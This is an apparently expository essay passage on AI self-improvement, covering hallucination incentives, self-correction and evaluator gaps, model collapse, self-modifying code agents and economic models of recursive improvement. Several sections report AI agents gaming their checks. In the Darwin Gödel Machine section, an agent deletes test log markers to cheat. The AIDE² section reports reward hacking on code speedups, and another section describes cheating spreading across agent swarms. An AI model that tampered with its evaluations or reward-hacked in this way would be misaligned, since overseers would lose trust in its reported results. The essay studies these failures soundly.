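Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices were consistent by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looking for loops like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. Random choices would produce a loop in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models tested, loops occurred less than 1 per cent of the time, and more capable models made more consistent choices.

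Omohundro expected systems to remove their own inconsistencies, but here consistency rose as developers trained larger models on more text. However, other researchers showed the same year that such models' stated preferences can shift when the question format changes, so a model may be very consistent within one questionnaire and give different answers in the next. The consistency trend also comes mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier, so it may not have continued.

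### Why models guess

The most familiar fault of language models is hallucination, or stating falsehoods with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards such statements.

The first part compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, and uses a model to tell them apart by how probable it considers each one. A model that never produced falsehoods would give the false statements almost no probability, so it would do very well at this. If the statements are hard to tell apart, the model must therefore also produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

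share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − small corrections

The 2 is there because only half of the statements in the mixture are false. The corrections are small when there are many more plausible falsehoods than truths and the model is reasonably well calibrated.

Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only the first stage of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The argument relies on a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, which estimates how much one has never seen from how much one has seen only once. It doesn't apply to arithmetic or anything else that a model can work out. A model can also avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know.

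The second part explains why models don't say so more often. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right then gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a chance p of being right, a guess is then worth

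p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 75 per cent, a mistake loses three points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure does better by leaving the question blank.

OpenAI's results show that the scoring method can change which model ranks higher. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 per cent of the time, wrong 26 per cent, and declined to answer the rest. The older model is slightly better by accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each mistake loses one, it scores −51 out of 100 and the newer model scores −4.

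Kalai and colleagues have shown that developers have a reason to produce models that guess, but they haven't shown how much of the guessing it explains. Changing the scoring also wouldn't help a model that misjudges its own chance of being right, as the models in the prediction-market test did. In the original results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, models were wrong more than 90 per cent of the time, usually with high confidence.

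### Do false statements become rarer?

Newer models have not always made fewer false statements than older ones. On OpenAI's test of questions about people, o1 made false claims 16 per cent of the time and its successor, o3, 33 per cent, partly because o3 made more claims overall. A few months later, in August 2025, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 made about 80 per cent fewer factual errors than o3 in ordinary use.

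Models can also become more accurate while still guessing just as often when they don't know the answer. In late 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis asked models factual questions that they could decline to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 37 per cent correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro about 53 per cent. On the remaining questions, both gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 88 per cent of the time. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 55 to 41 per cent of all questions, entirely because the newer model knew more.

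So far, errors have fallen fastest where developers can check answers and train on the results, as in mathematics. They have fallen more slowly where evaluators reward them, as with confident guessing and agreeing with the user, or can't see them, as with poor choices of research direction. More capable models will not automatically lose these faults, but the drop in errors from o3 to GPT-5 suggests that developers can reduce some of them quickly when they try.

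### Forecasts

Forecasting tests both accuracy and calibration, and nobody can train on the answers in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute scores models and people on the same kinds of questions about future events. It uses a version of the Brier score in which lower is better and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and 0.081 for human superforecasters.

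At that pace, the institute expected models to match the human score around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 it announced that they probably had. Good Judgment objects that the human score dates from 2024. Another weakness of the comparison is that about half the questions come from prediction markets, where a model may do well by staying close to the market price.

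Forecasting also gives one of the few direct comparisons with human improvement. GPT-4.5 scored about 23 per cent better than a model released two years earlier, while an hour of training improved volunteers' scores by 6 to 11 per cent. The volunteers improved far more per hour, but people get most of the available benefit from one lesson, whereas the models have kept improving from one generation to the next.

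### How much did the systems do themselves?

The AI systems did not produce most of this improvement themselves. Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors of 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. Because these factors multiply, we can use their logarithms to divide the growth in effective computation between them, which gives roughly 17 per cent to chips, 38 per cent to spending and 45 per cent to algorithms. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year, their share falls to 41 per cent, and if they improve tenfold, it rises to 64 per cent.

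The division is not exact, because some better algorithms save much more computation in large models than in small ones, so their benefit depends on the spending. The spending already includes the use of more data, since training on more text takes more computation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, and Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion.

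People also produced most of the better algorithms, and a growing number of people did this work. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's January figures, attributes the faster growth after 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as this method began to take up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

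AI systems have only recently contributed much to this progress, but their share is growing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a few per cent of the company's code before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. People therefore did nearly all the work behind the rise from GPT-4's three and a half minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour, but not behind the rise since then. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which it attributed mostly to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that speed-up.

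AI's contribution is greatest where someone has already set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster without changing its results. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

Choosing the goal is harder to measure. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion over the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, released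 five months later. The rise suggests that models' research judgement is improving, but the 51 per cent doesn't show that Opus 4.5 matched the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when they were wrong and the judge may favour answers like its own.

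## Whether a system can find and remove its own errors

Anthropic used a copy of Claude to decide whether Claude's suggestions were better than its researchers' choices. A system that improves itself has to make judgements like this at every step, because it must identify the better answer or version of its code before it can replace the worse one. Checking is often easier than solving. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but most can confirm with a pencil that 83 times 97 is 8,051. A system that identifies good answers more reliably than it produces them can use its own judgement to improve. Without that advantage, further rounds of self-correction may have no effect or make it worse.

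### How good the evaluator has to be

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. An evaluator that judges 80 per cent of the answers correctly then objects to 180 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. If the model switches every answer the evaluator objects to, its score falls to 800. A weaker model that started with 500 right answers would rise to 800. When a system replaces every rejected answer, the evaluator helps only if it is better at judging answers than the system is at producing them.

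The system could instead discard the rejected answers. The evaluator accepts 720 of the stronger model's 900 right answers and 20 of its 100 wrong ones, so about 97 per cent of the answers that remain are right. In general, if a share a of the answers is right, and the evaluator accepts a fraction s of the right answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of right answers among those it accepts is

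a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·f)

This is higher than a whenever s is higher than f. An evaluator that is less accurate than the model can therefore still pick out good training examples, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A model that judges its own work may not meet even this lower standard, because the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right.

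*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the change in the average score of a model's answers when an evaluator filters or reweights them. In the example, the gap is about 7 percentage points. The paper also uses a relative gap, which divides this change by the largest possible gain. The stronger model could gain at most 10 points, so its relative gap is about 73 per cent. To make the gain last, developers still have to train the model on the selected answers.

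### Asking a model to check its work

In 2023, leading language models were bad at judging their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, then review their answer and use the review to answer again, up to twice. In another version, they used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

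| Model and subject | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers in mathematics to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The key prevented this. On the common-sense test, which had five options per question, the key also narrowed the choice by ruling out wrong answers. A model that guessed at random among the remaining options would correct half of its mistakes in two tries, which would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent, so its reviews added very little beyond what guessing would achieve.

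Part of the drop in scores came from the wording of the request, since asking a model to report serious problems suggests that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer, its mathematics score fell by just half a point after one review, but none of the wordings they tried raised scores.

They also had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate their answers. After two rounds, which took nine answers in all, the model scored 83.0 per cent in mathematics. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2 per cent. Voting doesn't require the model to identify its errors. It works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so it fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

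Developers have since trained models to check themselves. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach a Gemini model to improve on its first attempt at mathematics problems. Before training, its score fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second, whereas after training it rose from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's average score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. During training, it began pausing partway through a solution to reconsider and try another approach.

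The title of Huang and colleagues' paper therefore no longer describes the best models, at least in mathematics. But these models learned to check themselves with outside help, because known answers were used during training to reward the checks that worked. Checking habits learned from mathematics may not work as well in subjects without an answer key.

Researchers also disagree about how much this training adds to what a model can do. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that it made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts at each. The training seemed to make good answers more frequent without producing new kinds of solution. Researchers at Nvidia reported the same year that models trained for longer solved problems that the original model never solved.

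### Tasks where checking is no easier

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models from 2023 and 2024. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. The smallest models usually gained nothing from their own judgements. With some judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, which suggests that larger models had more to gain from checking themselves.

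The gap almost vanished for factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered about 41 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers added less than one percentage point. A model that has never learned who won a particular match cannot check an answer any better than it can produce one, so it would have to look the answer up.

Sudoku should be the opposite case, since checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, the same model's success rate rose from about 9 to 26 per cent when it selected among its own attempts. But most of the smaller models gained nothing, probably because they couldn't reliably check a grid.

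The gains also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the answers they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for large models as for small ones. By then a model was producing mostly answers that it would accept, including some wrong ones, so filtering removed few of them. The models' answers also became less varied. The models solved more problems than before when allowed a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many, perhaps because they had rejected some answers that were unusual but correct.

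Combining different ways of checking widened the largest Qwen-2 model's gap to 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method. A stronger model was also a better evaluator for a weaker one. But whoever has the strongest model can't use that solution, and Song and colleagues found that a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. In July 2026, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* still described self-improvement as consistently leveling off and models' internal checks as fragile.

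### When training on one's own output helps

The outcome is much worse if nobody filters the answers. In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), researchers repeatedly trained Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on its own output. Its writing was fluent at first but repetitive and vague after five rounds. After ten, it often produced stock phrases or meaningless strings. Researchers call this model collapse.

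When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose a model uses an expression once in every 10,000 sentences, and its successor learns only from 10,000 of those sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the expression. If the successor never uses it, later models that learn only from the successor's output can't learn it either.

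Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that collapse is inevitable for any model that comes to depend on its own output. In his framework, each round of training uses a mixture:

training data = α × real data + (1 − α) × the model's own output

Zenil assumes that each round uses a finite sample and that α, the share of fresh real data, shrinks towards zero. He considers this necessary because a truly autonomous system would have to rely mostly on itself. He then argues that the model loses variety, as in the example of the rare expression, and that its picture of the world drifts away from the truth.

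The drift works like a random walk. Suppose each round shifts some average in the model by a random error of about one unit. With no real data to correct it, the average will typically be about 10 units off after 100 rounds and 100 units off after 10,000. If a tenth of the data in each round is fresh and real, the error stays at around 2.3 units no matter how many rounds follow. A modest supply of outside evidence can therefore limit this kind of drift, and Zenil concludes that such a supply is always needed.

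But a shrinking share of real data does not by itself cause collapse. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if developers keep the original data and add each model's output to it. The share of real data still falls towards zero, but in their simplest mathematical model the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value. In the same model, the error grows with every round if new output replaces the old data. Zenil's argument depends on the random error in each round staying about the same size, but that error shrinks as the dataset grows.

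Zenil also argues that a filter can't rescue the process unless it is perfect, because the model will learn to exploit any flaw in it. He exempts cases where a formal system that a computer can run, such as the rules of a game, determines what is true. This exemption covers AlphaZero and much of mathematics and programming. In other cases, he is right that a model can exploit a filter's flaws, but his conclusion is too strong, because an imperfect filter can provide a real gain for a while even if the model later learns to get around it. The evaluator in the earlier example was wrong a fifth of the time and still raised the share of right answers from 90 to 97 per cent.

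*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model using its own most common answer in place of an answer key. On three of the test sets, the most common answer was right more often than a single answer, so the model could learn from it. At first, the more the model's answers agreed, the more likely they were to be correct. With longer training, however, the model could earn its reward by confidently agreeing with itself on wrong answers.

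Simple filters worked better in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). The researchers taught small models to add numbers of up to ten digits, let them attempt slightly longer sums, and trained them on the results. They discarded suspiciously short answers and kept those that won a majority vote. As the sums gradually got longer, the models learned to add 100-digit numbers. The method depended on each new set of problems being only slightly harder than those the models could already solve, so that most of their answers were right.

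Training a model on its own output can also help it learn more from real data. In his thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) has a model write new text based on a fixed collection of human text. Training on both improved the model's basic abilities without help from a stronger model. This is consistent with the mathematics. A student who has read a textbook once can learn more by writing notes and working through its arguments, although the notes contain no facts that weren't in the book.

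Even a filter that never accepts a wrong answer can distort the training data. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and solves 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. If it trains only on its correct solutions, 90 per cent of its examples will be easy. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this imbalance, which researchers call a Matthew effect. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that, when a model also writes its own practice tasks, the filter that selects tasks for training affects stability more than the design of the reward does.

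### Programs that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with programming tests. The system started with a simple coding agent, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analysed the records of its own attempts, proposed an improvement, and changed its own code to make it. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

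The first agent solved 20 per cent of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and the best agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and had begun to make several attempts and choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents' improvements were general or specific to their tests. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the first agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the best one scored 59.5 per cent, so the improvements worked well with a different model. They carried over less evenly to different tasks. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, but the one that had developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

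Keeping the archive also mattered. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. In a test without the archive, the system always modified its latest version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also tapered off early when the original agent made all the changes. But the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents stayed fixed throughout. A single run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks.

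The same system produced the agent that cheated on the test for hallucinated tool use by deleting the log markers. That agent reached the maximum score of 2 after only two changes, while the best honest agent in the same run scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the cheating agent. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers. They had also hidden the checking code, because agents cheated more often when they could see it.

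AIDE², which the company Weco AI first reported in July 2026, keeps its evaluator further from the agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs for a set of tasks, such as training a machine-learning model, and sees a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent gets a better average score on data that the agent never sees. Every version has the same budget for each task, so it can't improve its score by using a larger budget.

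Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent switched strategies when it got stuck. It also replaced its growing history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for trying things.

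A rising grade alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because the system picks the best result from many noisy measurements. If all 99 rewrites had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about 2.5 standard deviations above average by chance. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The agent improved on the first agent and matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. One benchmark involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks.

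The researchers also looked for reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether the code was still faster in a real training program. The first agent cheated in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the final one in 32 per cent and the engineers' agent in 39 per cent. The drop from the first agent to the final one is encouraging, since the system had never selected for honesty. But the final agent cheated in only about three fewer cases than the engineers' agent.

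One of the final agent's changes repaired a faulty scoring program that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can repair its own scoring can also tamper with it, as the descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Another change added a rule to guard against picking a solution that had scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agent's choices, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. It survived because it did no harm, as a neutral mutation can in a species.

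Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents in the outer loop, to see whether it was better at making improvements. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. Three runs are too few to tell which agent is better, and the researchers say a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive.

Cheating is common in this kind of work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analysed thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up code. It identified as a central failure the tendency to improve an easily computed score without improving the real objective, or even while harming it. In Lo and Zhao's model, more search doesn't solve this, because an agent with a faulty evaluator only reaches the wrong target sooner.

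Even a sound test can't distinguish between new versions of a system once they all pass every case. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports on a method for getting past this limit, in which the evaluators develop along with the agents. This can keep the tests difficult, but someone has to make sure that the new tests still measure the right thing.

### Proofs that a computer can check

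Mathematics largely avoids these problems. Lean checks every step of a proof by fixed rules and rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it sounds. This makes f practically zero in the formula for filtering, so everything the checker accepts is right even if the model is wrong 999,999 times in a million. The model can therefore fail many times, as long as it occasionally finds a correct proof.

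OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows how useful it is for a system to find and remove its own errors. According to Lo and Zhao, the agents tried different formulations, shared what they found, and built on the most promising results. After searching for 88 hours, they wrote the proof in Lean and checked it in another 17. Human referees can take months or years to check a long proof, and they sometimes miss errors.

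The formal check came at the end, so the agents presumably had to judge for themselves which ideas were promising during much of the search. Bad judgement at that stage would have wasted time, but the checker would still have rejected a false proof. This is far safer than letting an agent's mistakes become part of its next version.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether its formal statement means what people think it means. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a problem into Lean, the system may correctly prove a different theorem. People have to check the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. Outside mathematics, a logical check isn't enough, since a medical theory can be free of logical errors and still be wrong about the body.

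### Evaluators that share the same faults

Where there is no proof checker, developers often ask a model to evaluate the work. Models tend to overrate their own work. When Song and colleagues asked models to mark their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common mark was 10. More capable models in Hong's tests at Epoch AI still preferred their own output to better human work. A system with this bias could reject a real improvement because it came from another source, and its own evaluation would not reveal the mistake.

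Adding evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors independently, fewer than 1 per cent of errors will get past all three. If they have identical blind spots, 20 per cent still will. Copies of a single model are likely to be closer to the second case.

Agents can also pick up one another's faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Agents that share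 their findings can therefore spread bad methods as well as good ones.

Even after an error is found, a correction may not remove it everywhere. In December 2026 Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training meant to give models good values and behaviour "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that stops flattering users in the conversations its developers test may still flatter them elsewhere, so the developers may wrongly think they have fixed the fault.

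Some corrections do carry over. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it but not on separate audits. The advice training probably worked better because it taught reasons that applied to many situations. The gap between test scores and audits also means that developers need to judge a correction by a test that played no part in the training, as Srikanth and colleagues had for AIDE², rather than by the test that prompted it.

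### People miss their own mistakes too

People are also much better at finding faults in other people's reasoning than in their own. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve logic problems and explain their answers. Later they judged explanations that supposedly came from others, but one was their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong, so they could recognise a bad argument once they no longer thought it was theirs.

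Language models have a similar weakness. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, the 14 models it tested failed to correct about 64 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. The models had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it without a prompt, like the students who accepted the rule about sunk costs but didn't notice when it applied.

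On school and university tests, however, people seem to have been better at revising their answers than the models of 2023. In 2005 Justin Kruger and colleagues checked more than 1,500 exam papers for erased answers. About half of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a quarter did the reverse. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The students had the advantage of changing answers only when they had some reason to, whereas researchers asked GPT-3.5 to review every answer.

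Science can correct itself even when individual scientists can't see their own errors. A rival who wants to prove a theory wrong can look for errors its author can't see, and an experiment can show that both of them are wrong. AI developers can arrange something similar by using different models as critics, keeping some tests private, and running experiments. They can also have a copy of a system review that system's work without any record of who wrote it, which isn't possible with people. But copies trained on the same data may still accept the same wrong argument, whether or not they are told who wrote it.

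## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A system that can find its own errors may still improve more and more slowly, because the remaining errors take more work to find, or it may improve faster, because a better system is better at research. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard method that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### A model with one deciding number

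Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much computation for the same result. Let R stand for research effort, whether it comes from people or from AI systems. In the model,

yearly growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth each time A doubles.

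The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. In the long run, r is the number of times A doubles each time research effort doubles. As long as people do all the research, A can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing too.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling A lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to A. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the extra effort more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if the first takes a year and λ is 1.

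| Returns to research | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 months |
| r = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| r = 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so the formula must break down before then. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and when r is 0.5, A rises by the same amount every year. This is slower than exponential growth, but A still eventually passes any given level, whereas Yudkowsky's reactor levels off for good when k is below one.

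Cunningham and colleagues call the first case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. They point out that full automation of research doesn't guarantee it. In the last row of the table, AI does all the research and progress still fades. Good was therefore wrong to think an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

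### When thinking can't replace experiments

The model so far treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both ideas and computing power to test them. Suppose r is 2, every idea needs an experiment, and the company has a fixed stock of chips. Extra AI researchers then add nothing, so R stays constant while ideas get harder to find. The five doublings take 12, 17, 24, 34 and 48 months, so progress slows down instead of speeding up, even though r is the same.

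There are cases in between. In a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which Kwa (2026) describes, research speed is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Ten times as much labour on the same chips then gives about 3.5 times the speed. In the case where r is 2, this makes the doublings take 12, 11.6, 11.2, 10.8 and 10.4 months, so progress accelerates only slightly.

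Better algorithms also reduce the computing power an experiment needs, which would ease the bottleneck if researchers could keep learning from experiments of the same size. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used AI companies' spending to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. The two looked like good substitutes if the size of experiments stayed fixed, but hardly substitutes at all if experiments had to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

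A shortage of training chips could also limit the gains, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training computation, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until the company gets more chips. Past algorithms did help large models more than small ones, but that may be because developers expected their models to keep growing and looked for algorithms that would suit larger ones.

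### What past research shows about r

In the best-known study of research productivity, published in 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined whether ideas are getting harder to find. They found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but the economy's productivity had not grown any faster. The growth each researcher produced had halved about every 13 years. They found similar declines in farming, medicine and chipmaking.

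Thorstad relies on such declines to argue against runaway growth, but a decline by itself doesn't tell us whether r is above or below 1. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that r is about a third. In chipmaking, the 18-fold rise in research effort, or about 4.2 doublings, went with about 21 doublings of the transistors on a chip, so r was about 5. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, yet a loop with an r of 5 would accelerate enormously. (A chip with twice as many transistors can't do twice as much chip research, so this loop never closed.)

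Estimates for AI software are closer to 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because algorithms improved about threefold a year while staff and chip supply each grew about threefold too. They also collect other estimates of algorithmic progress, which give different values of r. With research effort still tripling each year, r would be 0.4 if algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, 0.8 if they improved 2.5-fold, and 2.1 if they improved tenfold. We therefore can't tell from the existing data whether fully automated AI research would speed up or slow down.

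### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency corresponds to about 7 points on this index. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 7 points at least triple research effort, or increase it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

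The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI raises their output fourfold. That is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, a threefold gain in efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold.

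Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is plausible, but an error of a factor of two could reverse it. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. But the fourfold figure is probably too high and covers only labour. With Greenblatt's exponents, four times the labour gives 2.1 times the research speed, or about 5 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues call their result a rough calculation and expect AI's contribution per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

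The companies' behaviour suggests that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI would be unlikely to divert that much scarce computing power from experiments if the models weren't useful. There is also a financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still provide most of the money they spend.

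Several things could weaken the loop. Some improvements have little room to grow. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast on that chip. AI may also speed up only some parts of model development, which would produce a burst of progress that ends when the other parts become the bottleneck. Better data may account for much of what looks like algorithmic progress, and some of those gains, such as those from filtering out bad text, come only once. Local political opposition can also block new data centres, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

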